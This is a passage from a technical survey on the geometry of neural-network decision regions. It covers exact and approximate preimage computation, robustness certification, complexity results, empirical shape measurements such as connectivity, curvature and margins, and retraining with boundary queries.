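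The next step undoes the ReLUs. Let s1 and s2 be their inputs. If both units are on, the condition becomes s1 + s2 ≥ 2. If only the first is on, it becomes s1 ≥ 2, and if only the second is on, it becomes s2 ≥ 2. If both are off, the hidden values are (0, 0), which fail the condition, so this case contributes no polyhedron. Replacing s1 by x1 + x2 and s2 by x1 − x2 gives the three polyhedra of class B.

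In a deeper network, each surviving piece can split again at every layer. A network with k layers of n ReLUs each can produce up to 2^(kn) pieces, though Forets and Schilling found that most of them were empty in networks with many units per layer. Forets and Schilling credit the method to Maire, who applied it in 1999 to sigmoids approximated by straight segments. They adapted it to ReLUs, whose range is unbounded.

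An exact preimage can show which inputs produce outputs that never occurred in training. Forets and Schilling trained a network with six hidden units to compute x²/20 for x between −20 and 20, then computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. They found two intervals, from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48. The correct inputs have absolute values between 44.72 and 45.83, so the network was far off outside its training range, and also asymmetric.

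They also proved that the network never outputs a negative number, because the preimage of the negative numbers is empty. A gradient search could not have shown this. (For this network the last layer is proof enough, as it adds 0.33 to a sum of ReLU outputs with positive weights.)

### Exact slices through large networks

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes decision regions exactly, but only within a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space, such as the plane through three training images. Within the slice, each first-layer unit switches along a straight line. The algorithm finds where these lines cross, links neighbouring crossings into a graph, and extracts the smallest closed loops, which are the outlines of the linear regions. Inside each region, the second-layer units also switch along straight lines, so the same procedure divides it further. After the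 last hidden layer, two logits tie along a straight line in each region, and these pieces together form the decision boundary.

Restricting the computation to a two-dimensional slice keeps the number of regions manageable. n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 regions, which is 500,501 for 1,000 lines, whereas 1,000 units have 2^1000 possible activation patterns. SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a randomly initialized layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, it found 1,000 regions in about seven minutes.

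Humayun and colleagues computed the boundary exactly, so they could sample as many points from it as they liked. On a clothing classifier, the points between "top" and "trouser" were ambiguous images with features of both. On a digit classifier, some of the points between 2 and 3 looked clearly like a 3, which suggests the boundary is in the wrong place there.

A slice can also make a connected region look disconnected. On the line x1 = 0 in the example network, class B appears as two pieces, above x2 = 2 and below x2 = −2, although they are connected through the right-hand side of the plane. A distance to the boundary measured within a slice is only an upper bound on the distance in the full input space. From the origin, the nearest boundary point is 2 away on this line but only 1 away in the plane. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists an efficient extension to slices of more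 than two dimensions as future work.

### Inner and outer approximations

An inner approximation of a decision region contains only inputs from that region but may miss some. An outer approximation contains the whole region and may also include inputs with other labels. Both can be far simpler than the exact region.

They come from replacing each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If the input z of a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

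αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. (If z cannot change sign, the unit is already linear.) Combining these bounds through all the layers gives one linear function that is never above F and another that is never below it. Where the lower one is positive, the label must be A. Where the upper one is negative, it cannot be.

On the square in the example, both sums lie between −4 and 4, so the line above each ReLU is z/2 + 2. The lower bound is then F ≥ −2 − x1, which is not positive anywhere in the square, so the inner approximation of class A has no area. The outer approximation is much better with α = 1 for both units. The upper bound is then F ≤ 2 − 2x1, which leaves the part of the square where x1 ≤ 1. Its area is 12, or 9% more than A's true area of 11. With α = 0, the upper bound would be F ≤ 2, which excludes nothing.

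Splitting tightens the bounds because each sum has a narrower range in each part. If the square is cut at x1 = 0, both sums lie between −4 and 2 in the left half, and the lower bound there is positive for x1 < −1. A split can also separate the inputs that turn a particular unit on from those that turn it off, and that unit then needs no approximation.

| Split | Inner approximation of A | Share of A |
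|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0% |
| at x1 = 0 | 4 | 36% |
| first unit on or off | 5.33 | 48% |
| both units on or off | 11 | 100% |

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this process. Its algorithm picks the part where the approximation misses the most, splits it, and adjusts α by gradient steps to enlarge the inner approximation or shrink the outer one. It can stop at any time with a valid result. Splitting on the inputs works well when there are few of them, but high-dimensional inputs such as images require splitting on ReLUs.

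The table gives their results for inner approximations. The exact method they compared with dates from 2020. PREMAP stopped once it had covered 90% of the preimage in the first two tasks and 75% in the others.

| Task | Hidden units | Method | Polytopes | Share covered | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| choosing a parking space | 2 × 10 | exact | 13 | 100% | 3,175 |
| choosing a parking space | 2 × 10 | PREMAP | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 |
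| aircraft collision avoidance | | exact | 131 | 100% | 6,363 |
| aircraft collision avoidance | | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 |
| balancing a pole | 2 × 64 | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 31 |
| Dubinsrejoin (aerospace control) | 2 × 256 | PREMAP | 677 | 75.0% | 590 |
| one MNIST digit, pixels ±0.09 | 6 × 100 | PREMAP | 563 | 75.1% | 366 |

Leaving out the last few per cent of the region made the computation hundreds or thousands of times faster on the first two tasks. The digit result covers three quarters of a small box around a single image, which is a tiny part of the class's decision region.

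An earlier method, INVPROP, published by Kotha and colleagues in 2023, uses the required output to narrow the ranges of the hidden units. In the example network, an input can have the label A only if the two hidden values add up to at most 2, so neither unit's sum can exceed 2, and its range shrinks from −4 to 4 to −4 to 2. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, INVPROP gave a slightly tighter outer approximation than PREMAP on the parking task and took less time. PREMAP was faster on three larger control networks. For a network that lands a spacecraft, PREMAP's outer approximation was 25% too large after 50 seconds, and INVPROP's was 38% too large after 358 seconds.

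### Convolutional networks and statistical guarantees

Recent work has extended these methods to convolutional networks. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) improved PREMAP by splitting on the ReLUs with the loosest linear bounds and drawing fresh samples when a part contains too few. They tested the new version, PREMAP2, on 32 by 32 pixel images of traffic signs in which a patch of 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels could take any colours. For a small convolutional network, PREMAP2 covered 90% of the patch patterns that leave the label unchanged within ten minutes in 70% of cases, compared with 36% for PREMAP.

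How the algorithm splits the problem can matter more than which version of it is used. On Dubinsrejoin, with a narrower input range than in the table, Björklund and colleagues restricted both versions to splitting on ReLUs. After ten minutes, PREMAP2 had covered 46.5% of the preimage and PREMAP had covered none of it. Zhang and colleagues had covered 75% for the same range in about three minutes by splitting the inputs instead.

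*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Its method, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random inputs and uses them to train decision trees, which divide the input space into boxes. If a box seems to contain only the requested label, the method draws n new points from it and accepts the box if all of them have that label. If less than a fraction R of the box's volume has that label, the box passes this test with a probability below Rⁿ. For R = 0.995, keeping that probability below 0.001 takes ln 0.001 / ln 0.995 points, which rounds up to 1,379.

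On the wider Dubinsrejoin range, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, and about 0.3% of the boxes' volume had the wrong label. In the same tests, PREMAP covered 79% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds, without any errors. RF-ProVe's 0.001 probability of accepting a bad box applies to each box separately, so if the trees propose 1,000 bad boxes, one will be accepted on average. An error of 0.3% may be acceptable in a description of a region, but a proof that no boundary point lies near an input must have no errors.

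Some uses need only an outer approximation. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) searches for states that violate the conditions of a neural safety certificate, a network meant to show that a controlled system stays safe. It checks each sampled state exactly before training on it, so a region that is too large only wastes samples. Missing a region, however, would leave violations uncorrected.

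### Certifying a radius

A certified radius is a distance from an input within which there is no boundary point. If a heuristic search finds a boundary point at exactly that distance, that point is the nearest one.

Mixed-integer programming, which combines continuous variables with variables that can only be 0 or 1, can compute the largest such radius. Let z be a unit's input, between l and u, and h its output. A variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, turns the ReLU into four linear inequalities:

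h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The solver minimizes the distance to the original input subject to these constraints and F ≤ 0. It does not have to try every pattern, because it discards a group of patterns once a bound shows that none of them contains a point closer than the best found so far.

For the input (0.2, 0.6) in the example network, the nearest boundary point is 0.8 away with both units on, 0.849 away with only the first on, and 1.789 away with only the second on. There is no boundary point with both off. Checking all four cases proves that (1, 0.6) is the nearest boundary point, which local searches that stopped at (0.8, 1.2) could not do.

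Often it is enough to certify one given radius. Suppose each coordinate of (0.2, 0.6) may change by up to 0.5. The two sums then lie between −0.2 and 1.8 and between −1.4 and 0.6, and the linear bounds give

F ≥ 1.4 − 1.2x1 − 0.6x2.

At the corner (0.7, 1.1) the right-hand side is −0.1, so the bound does not rule out a change of label. Splitting on the second unit shows that F is at least 0.2 where the unit is off and at least 0.5 where it is on, so the label is A throughout the box. With more than two classes, the verifier has to repeat the check for every other class.

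Given enough time, a complete verifier always produces a proof or a counterexample. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes how these tools use mixed-integer programs, logic solvers that handle arithmetic, or repeated splitting with linear bounds. In practice, they can run out of time. Zhang and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on an MNIST digit. It certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.026 in 3.4 seconds but had not reached a result for 0.04 after 267 seconds.

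PREMAP took three seconds to find two polytopes that cover an estimated 100% of the larger box. Every input in the polytopes provably has the right label, but Zhang and colleagues estimated the coverage from random points. If 10,000 random points all fall inside the polytopes, up to 0.03% of the box could still lie outside them (at 95% confidence), and even a much smaller region could contain a boundary point.

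### How hard the problem is

The basic problem in verification is reachability, which means deciding whether any input satisfies given linear conditions on both the input and the output. For ReLU networks this is NP-complete, a result that Wurm credits to Katz and colleagues and to Sälzer and Lange. The problem is in NP because, given a correct activation pattern, a "yes" answer can be checked efficiently by solving a linear program.

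It is as hard as any problem in NP because a small network can encode a logic puzzle. The standard puzzle, 3-SAT, has n variables that can be true or false and m clauses such as "a or not b or c", and asks whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Wurm's network has one input per variable. For the variable a, with input z, it computes

2ReLU(z − ½) − 2ReLU(z − 1),

which is 0 up to z = ½ and rises to 1 at z = 1. A mirror image of this function represents "not a". For each clause the network adds up its three terms and caps the sum at 1, and the output is the total over all clauses. With inputs of 0 and 1 the output is the number of satisfied clauses, and values in between never do better than the 0s and 1s they round to. The output can therefore reach m only if the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs just 1,201 units.

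Certification is the opposite problem of deciding whether no input violates a condition, and it is co-NP-complete. A "no" is easy to check because one counterexample is enough. Wurm proves that the same is true of an inversion problem, deciding whether all permitted inputs that produce an output in a given set lie within a distance δ of each other. In the example network, restricted to the square, the inputs that produce the logits (2, 0) fill the entire left quarter. This quarter is 4 units across, so the answer is "no" for any δ below 4.

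For the proof, Wurm adds an unused input t between 0 and 1 to a reachability problem. If any input x reaches the target, so do (x, 0) and (x, 1), which are a distance of 1 apart. If none does, the preimage is empty and the condition holds trivially. Wurm points out that the argument relies on empty preimages and leaves open whether the question is as hard when the preimage is known to be nonempty. Anyone who has observed an actual output knows that its preimage is nonempty.

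A variation on the clause network suggests that it is. Let d be the distance from the point where every input is ½, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate so that ReLUs can compute it. The new network outputs the larger of the clause count and m − d, so its output at that point is always m. No other point gives m unless the puzzle has a solution, in which case there is another at least ½ away.

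Computing the exact preimage is even harder. Marzari and colleagues cite a proof that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of such a puzzle. Nancy and colleagues conclude that their exact analytical method takes exponential time and is impractical for large networks.

These results mean that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer such questions quickly and correctly for every ReLU network. Wurm also reports a result by Soltanalian that, under a similar assumption, adding random noise to every weight and bias does not make exact verification fast on average, so the hard cases are not limited to finely tuned weights.

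But a particular trained network can be much easier to analyse than the worst case. The parking network has 20 hidden units and so up to 1,048,576 patterns, yet the exact preimage of each of its four classes consists of only 7 to 20 polytopes. A small network can still take a long time to analyse, since the digit classifier on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time has only 600 hidden units.

Hardness results for exact answers also do not rule out good estimates. With 10,000 random points, an estimate of A's share of the square would typically be off by about half a percentage point, and the error would be no larger for the same share in 784 dimensions. But such a sample does little to rule out small regions. If another class filled a millionth of the square, 10,000 points would miss it 99% of the time.

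## Measuring the shape of decision regions

Researchers can estimate the size of a decision region from a random sample of labelled inputs. To learn about its shape, they have the classifier label points along lines between images, across planes or around boundary points. The results depend heavily on where those lines, planes and boundary points lie.

### Connected, convex and star-shaped regions

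A region is connected if a path inside it joins any two of its points, and convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. Class B in the example network is connected but not convex. 79% of the straight line from (0.5, 1.9) to (0.5, −1.9) lies in class A, but a detour made of two straight segments through (2, 0) stays in class B.

Fawzi and colleagues wrote an algorithm that looks for such detours. It first tries the straight line between two inputs with the same label. If that fails, it takes the midpoint, moves it to the nearest input with the right label if necessary, and repeats the process on each half of the path. In the example, the midpoint (0.5, 0) has the label A and moves to (1, 0). Both halves still cut through class A, so the algorithm splits them again, and the path gradually bends around the corners of the boundary.

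They tested CaffeNet, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, on 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds:

- two photographs with the same label
- a photograph and a picture of something else, with an adversarial perturbation that gives it the photograph's label
- a photograph and an image of random noise, perturbed in the same way

The algorithm found a path for every pair. For each kind of pair, 1,000 successes in a row imply with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of such pairs have no path. The test could still miss small islands if no pair has a point in them, like those that Melnik and Pollack's exact method found in small networks. The algorithm also checks only sampled points on each line, so it could miss a thin strip of another class between them.

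The regions were not convex. A random mixture of two images from the same region stayed in the region about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested whole lines instead of single mixtures. This test is stricter because a line fails if any point on it leaves the region. In their network for classifying images of ships and planes, 89% of the lines between correctly classified test images of ships stayed in the ship region. The least-connected ship image had such lines to 220 others, and paths made of these lines connected every pair.

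They conclude that the ship region is star-shaped. A star-shaped region has a centre, a point from which the straight line to every other point stays inside the region. Class B has one at (2, 0), although the straight line between (0.5, 1.9) and (0.5, −1.9) leaves the region. The ship results do not establish that a centre exists, because a disc with a small hole in the middle would give similar results. Most straight lines in the disc miss the hole, and a path can always go round it, but the disc has no such centre because the hole blocks the line from any point to the points directly behind it. The number of unbroken lines from the least-connected ship does not show whether a centre exists. A ship with unbroken lines to all the others would be much better evidence, though only for the ships in the test.

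A line test also needs points that are close enough together. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary set the spacing using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. If F changes by at most L per unit of distance, no boundary point lies within |F|/L of an input. In the example network L is 2, so the label cannot change within 0.2 of (0.5, 1.9), where F is −0.4.

### Curvature near natural images

The curvature of a boundary measures how fast its direction changes. At a boundary point z, Fawzi and colleagues compute it along a direction v that lies in the boundary as

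κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. For F = 4 − x1² − x2², the boundary is a circle of radius 2. H is −2 times the identity matrix and the gradient has length 4, so κ is −½. The size is one over the radius, and the sign is negative because F is positive inside the circle. Swapping the two classes reverses the sign.

In a ReLU network, H is zero wherever the activation pattern is constant, so the boundary bends only at the creases. In the example network, the boundary turns by 45 degrees at the corner (1, 1). Its curvature measured over a distance h across the corner is about 0.79/h, so the result depends on h.

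Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks, LeNet and NiN. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few. Many of the curved directions were the same from image to image. The 200 most important of these, computed from 100 training images, also had high curvature near images outside that set.

Adversarial perturbations lie largely along these shared directions. For LeNet, the component of a perturbation inside the 200-dimensional subspace had on average 64% of the perturbation's full length. For random noise the figure was 25%, close to the expected value of √(200/3072) ≈ 0.255. Noise confined to the subspace also changed far more labels than noise outside it.

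The sign of the average curvature separated original images from adversarially perturbed ones in 93% to 97% of cases. A small adversarial perturbation moves an image just across the boundary. The nearest boundary point hardly changes, but the two classes swap roles, which reverses the sign. (The average for original images is negative in the paper's text but positive in its table of results.) The method became less accurate when Fawzi and colleagues enlarged the perturbations, as expected of a test that relies on the nearby boundary.

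A boundary can be nearly flat around each image and still bend a great deal between images, so these findings do not necessarily conflict with Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's view that boundaries are highly nonlinear. They plotted softmax values along lines between boundary points, which would stay at one half if the boundary were flat. In the example network, the line from (1, 0) to (0, 2) passes through (0.5, 1), where class A has a softmax value of 0.62. That line connects two flat pieces of boundary, so a measurement near either end would have found no curvature.

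### Thickness depends on confidence

*Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) measures how gradually a classifier's predicted probabilities shift from one class to another. The method draws random line segments and averages the distance along them over which the difference between the two classes' probabilities moves between two chosen values. The paper argues that a thin boundary is easier to attack.

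On the line from the origin to (2, 0) in the example network, class A's softmax lead over class B falls from 0.5 at x1 = 0.45 to zero at x1 = 1, which gives a thickness of 0.55. A segment that crosses the same stretch at 45 degrees gives 0.78, so the result depends on the choice of segment. It also depends on the scale of the logits, since multiplying both logits by ten leaves the boundary in place but reduces the thickness along the original line to 0.055. Thickness therefore describes the softmax values near the boundary as much as the shape of the regions.

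### Sampling the boundary between two classes

Bisection between two training images finds a boundary point, but the point often looks like a double exposure and may involve a third class. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* introduces DeepDIG, which looks for ties between two particular classes at images that resemble real ones. It has three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder to reproduce images of one class with small changes that give them the label of the other.
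2. Train another autoencoder to change these images back to the original label.
3. Bisect between the results of steps 1 and 2 until the two classes' probabilities differ by less than 0.0001. If a midpoint has the label of a third class, give up.

The table shows how often the bisection succeeded, compared with bisection between random training images of the two classes and between images with similar features.

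| Network | Classes | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1 and 2 | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1 and 2 | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | car and bird | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | car and bird | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

Failed bisections also provide information about the regions. On CIFAR-10, at least 86% of the bisections between a random car and a random bird ran into a third class.

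DeepDIG measures how complicated a boundary is by drawing lines between its boundary samples and dividing the number of label changes on each line by the number of points checked. On MNIST, the average was 0.037 for the convolutional network and 0.018 for the fully connected one. Of the convolutional network's boundaries between 0 and another digit, the one with 9 was the most complicated and the one with 5 the simplest. Scores are only comparable between tests with the same number of points per line, because checking twice as many points and finding the same number of label changes halves the score. A boundary that isn't flat can also have a low score. In the example network, the line between the boundary points (0, 2) and (0, −2) runs entirely through class A, so the label never changes along it.

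Another of the paper's measures is harder to interpret. It fits linear classifiers, each to the features that training images of two classes produce just before the network's last layer. They correctly classified more than 99% of test images but only 37% to 83% of the boundary samples. The paper takes low accuracy on boundary samples as a sign of a complicated boundary in feature space. But the network's last layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in that space. The boundary samples lie almost exactly on it, so even a slight shift or tilt in the fitted surface can put many of them on the wrong side.

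### Near in one direction, far in another

The distance from an input to the boundary depends on which changes are allowed. In the example network, the boundary is 0.5 away from (0.5, 0) along x1 and 1.5 away along x2. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) defines the margin as the smallest perturbation within a given set of directions that changes the label, and estimates it with a version of DeepFool restricted to those directions.

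They first trained a network on artificial data with 100 dimensions. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise. The network classified all test data correctly.

| Permitted directions | Median margin |
|---|---|
| the separating direction | 2.5 |
| all 99 noise directions | 12.4 |
| 3 random directions within the noise | 102.0 |
| 3 random directions in the whole space | 27.9 |

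The boundary was close in the direction that carried information and far in the others. The comparison between 12.4 and 102 shows that sets of directions should be compared only when they are the same size, because a larger set offers more ways to reach the boundary. Three random directions in the whole space contain a little of the separating direction, which is enough to bring the boundary much closer, so measuring margins in random directions can miss the pattern.

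For photographs, nobody knows the informative directions in advance. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins along directions of different spatial frequencies, which range from broad changes in brightness (low) to fine grain (high). On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were more even across frequencies.

This pattern could come from the architecture rather than the data, so the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the margins largely swapped too. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. It had large margins at those frequencies, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about three percentage points lower than that of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary network classified only 27.45%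 of the filtered images correctly. The two interventions are good evidence that a network places its boundary close to the data in directions that helped it tell the training classes apart.

Small shifts in the training data can also change the shape of the boundary completely. In another artificial dataset, the classes were separated by a narrow gap along one direction and alternated in widely spaced bands along a second. When the gap was very small, the network learned a boundary for each band and made almost no use of the first direction. Once the gap passed a threshold, it learned a single, nearly straight boundary instead. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases.

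### Agreement between training runs

Two networks with the same accuracy can thus divide the input space quite differently, even when they differ only in their random starting weights. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) compares training runs by the distribution of their score gaps. If the distributions differ, the networks compute different functions, but networks with the same distribution may still label inputs differently. For example, suppose we reverse the sign of x1 in the example network, which swaps left and right. If the data is spread symmetrically around x1 = 0, the mirrored network has exactly the same distribution of F, but it labels (2, 0) as A instead of B.

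Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared the labels two networks give to the same points. They laid a plane through three randomly chosen training images and labelled 2,500 points on it with both networks. Their reproducibility score is the share of points with matching labels, averaged over 500 planes. They liken it to "intersection over union", but that measure would be lower (67% for an 80% match). The table gives results for CIFAR-10 networks trained in the standard way and with SAM, a method that favours weights that still give a low error when changed slightly.

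| Architecture | Agreement, standard | Agreement, SAM | Test accuracy, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG-19 | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

Two ResNet-18 runs that are each wrong on 4.7% of test images can disagree on at most 9.4% of them. They disagreed on 16.3% of the points on the planes, so test images alone would have understated the difference. The MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the transformer but less consistent, so accuracy does not explain the scores. Convolutional networks of different designs had similar regions, while transformers, MLP-Mixers and fully connected networks differed from them and from one another.

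Somepalli and colleagues also counted the separate pieces of decision regions in each plane. They gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and trained versions of ResNet-18 with different numbers of filters. The number of pieces peaked and agreement between runs dropped when the network was only just large enough to fit the training data. Both narrower and wider networks had smoother regions that were more consistent between runs.

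### Walking to a picture of something else

The path tests so far start from two given inputs. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, instead start from one photograph and try to get as close as possible to a photograph of something else without losing the original label. Each round of their Level Set Traversal has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy for the original class.
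2. Take the difference between the target and the current image, and remove the part that lies along the gradient.
3. Move a fraction of the remaining difference, and add a small correction that raises the original class's softmax value.
4. Stop if that value has fallen too far below its starting level.

With two inputs, the method makes little progress because removing the gradient direction leaves only one direction to move in. From (2, 0) to (0.5, 0.9), the difference is (−1.5, 0.9). The gradient is horizontal, so the search can only move vertically and, without the correction, ends at (2, 0.9), still 1.5 from its target. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so removing one direction leaves 150,527. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the part of the difference along it would typically be only about 0.26% of the difference's length, and the search could still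 cover almost the whole distance to the target.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tested about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each, on a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-S. In the table, confidence means the softmax value of the original class, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of points with confidence no more than 0.1 below the original photograph's, in triangles whose corners are that photograph and two final images.

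| Network | Original confidence | Root-mean-square pixel difference from target | Average confidence on straight lines to final images | Share of triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.96 | 51% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.029 | 0.93 | 79% |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.94 | 67% |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.046 | 0.73 | 43% |

With the ordinary ResNet-50, one walk turned a goose into what looked like a Scottish terrier, and the network still labelled it a goose with high confidence. The final image is close to an adversarial example of the terrier photograph. Such examples were already well known, but the straight line of confident "goose" images leading to this one was a new finding. When the researchers used a standard attack to give one photograph the label of another, confidence in that label fell to nearly zero on the straight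 line between the two. The two images may still lie in the same region, since Fawzi and colleagues found bent paths that connect pairs of this kind within one region.

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a star-like structure within the region, made up of lines from one point. Their result shows how many directions the region extends in and how far it reaches. It does not show that the whole region is star-shaped, because any collection of lines from one point is. The triangles show that the space between the lines often belongs to other classes or has much lower confidence.

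They also conclude that adversarial training makes this insensitivity worse. The triangle figures support this for ResNet-50, where the share rose from 51% to 79%, but for DeiT-S it fell from 67% to 43%. The triangles before and after adversarial training also have different corners, because the walks on adversarially trained networks ended farther from their targets. For DeiT-S, the resulting images still had visible traces of the original photograph. A fairer comparison would use the same images for both versions of each network.

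### What samples near the data leave out

Decision boundaries are unusually flat in the directions between images. Fawzi and colleagues found that the difference between two images had 10% of its length in the 200 directions in which LeNet's boundary is curved, compared with 25% for random noise and 64% for adversarial perturbations. A high success rate on lines between images therefore does not carry over to lines in other directions.

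Boundary points found by searching from data also reveal little about boundaries far from the data. Somepalli and colleagues examined decision regions on planes through images with randomly shuffled pixels and found large, uniform regions, rather than the detailed ones they saw between real images. In the examples they show of images made of uniform random noise, DenseNet labelled every image as a bird, while the vision transformer labelled them as frogs or cars.

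They support this with a theorem. Suppose the output f lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L/√n per unit of ℓ2 distance, where n is the number of pixel values. For an image of uniform noise, f then lies within t of its median with a probability of at least

1 − L exp(−2πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

For a CIFAR-10 image, t = 0.1 and L = 5, the formula gives 99.99%. But the outputs of networks with nearby adversarial examples change much faster. If a class's softmax value falls from almost 1 to one half over a distance of 0.17, the average that Carlini and Wagner's attack achieved on CIFAR-10, then L is at least about 160. The formula then gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The theorem therefore does not explain the uniform labels observed on noise in the networks tested.

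DeepDIG generates its digits with an autoencoder whose last hidden layer has 50 units, so the endpoints of its bisections lie on a surface of at most 50 dimensions, whereas the boundary has 783. This keeps the samples close to real digits, as intended, but a complexity score based on them describes only a small part of the boundary.

Two-dimensional slices have a similar limitation, since they can make a connected region look disconnected. In one of Fawzi and colleagues' slices, the straight line between two images crosses four other regions, although a path outside that slice joins the images without leaving their class. Counting the pieces in a slice is useful for comparing networks on the same slices, but it does not give the number of pieces in the full decision region.

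The choice of samples can reverse a ranking of architectures. Fully connected networks had simpler boundaries than convolutional ones by DeepDIG's measure on images of digits and clothing. Somepalli and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where the fully connected network had the most fragmented regions. The data and the networks also differed between the two studies, so the results don't show which architecture has simpler boundaries in general.

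All these studies measured image classifiers, and the latest dates from 2023. Their path tests do not transfer directly to text classifiers, because no sentence lies halfway between two others. It is possible to draw a line between the vectors a language model uses to represent words, but most points on that line do not correspond to any text.

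## Using boundary points to retrain, explain and copy a model

A classifier's decision boundary rarely matches the true boundary between the classes. Anyone who can compute points on the learned boundary can look up their true labels and retrain the network where it is wrong. They can also use these points to derive readable rules that explain the classifier's decisions, and an outsider can use them to build a copy of the classifier.

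### Retraining at the boundary

Hwang, Choi and colleagues (1991), in *Query-based learning applied to partially trained multilayer perceptrons*, start with a partly trained network that has a single output, trained towards 0 for one class and 1 for the other. Its decision boundary is where the output equals ½. Their method, query-based learning, has five steps:

1. Invert the network for the output ½ to find a boundary point.
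2. Compute the gradient of the output there. It is perpendicular to the boundary, and its length measures how steeply the output changes.
3. Use the point and the gradient to place a pair of inputs, one on each side of the boundary.
4. Ask an oracle, meaning any source of true labels, to label both.
5. Add the pair to the training data and continue training.

In the example network, an output of ½ corresponds to F = 0. Suppose inversion finds the boundary point (1, 0.6), while the true boundary nearby runs along x1 = 1.3. The gradient is horizontal, so a suitable pair is (0.9, 0.6) and (1.1, 0.6). The network labels the first A and the second B, but the oracle labels both A. Retraining on the second input pushes the boundary to the right. A random input would expose this error only if it fell between the two boundaries. Hwang and colleagues report that the method can need far fewer training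 examples than random sampling, and applied it to judging whether a power system is operating securely.

Park, in *On-line Learning in Pattern Classification Using Active Sampling*, gives a theoretical reason for querying at the boundary. The proof concerns a single input x and an oracle that sometimes errs. The probability that the oracle answers "B" rises with x and passes one half at the true boundary. After each answer, the learner moves its estimate of the boundary a fixed distance, left after "B" and right after "A".

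If the learner queries at its current estimate, the estimate is more likely than not to move towards the true boundary, whichever side it is on. No other query point guarantees this. For example, if the estimate is 0.9 and the true boundary is 1, a query at 1.2 will probably return "B" and move the estimate the wrong way. With more than one input, the learner must also decide where along the boundary to query, and the proof does not cover that choice.

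An oracle can also be a slow simulation. In *Query-Based Learning for Aerospace Applications*, Saad, Choi and colleagues (2003) wanted a network that a fighter pilot could use to check whether it was safe to eject, which depends on eight flight parameters, such as altitude, speed and roll angle. Simulating one ejection took about 4 seconds, too slow for use in flight, and simulating a reasonably fine grid of about 300 million cases would have taken about 35 years. Instead, they inverted the partly trained network to find inputs for which its output was 0.5, and simulated those cases.

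Adding random noise to training inputs often improves a network, but it can push an input near the boundary across it, leaving that input with the wrong label. Declaring a fatal ejection safe is worse than raising a false alarm, so Saad and colleagues suggest adding extra unsafe cases near the boundary, which makes the network more cautious.

### The triangle experiment

Lu and colleagues tested retraining on a problem simple enough to plot. A network with two inputs and ten hidden units had to output 0.99 inside a triangle and 0.01 outside it. They first trained it on 40 random points, then computed 14 points on the boundary of the region it had learned, where its output was 0.8. Four were the boundary points where one input was smallest or largest, and ten were the boundary points nearest to randomly chosen reference points. The first four showed how far the learned region extended, and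 the other ten filled in its outline.

They labelled all 14 points according to the true triangle, retrained the network, and repeated the process three more times. After training on 40 random and 56 boundary points, the network's region matched the triangle much better than the region learned by a network trained on 200 random points.

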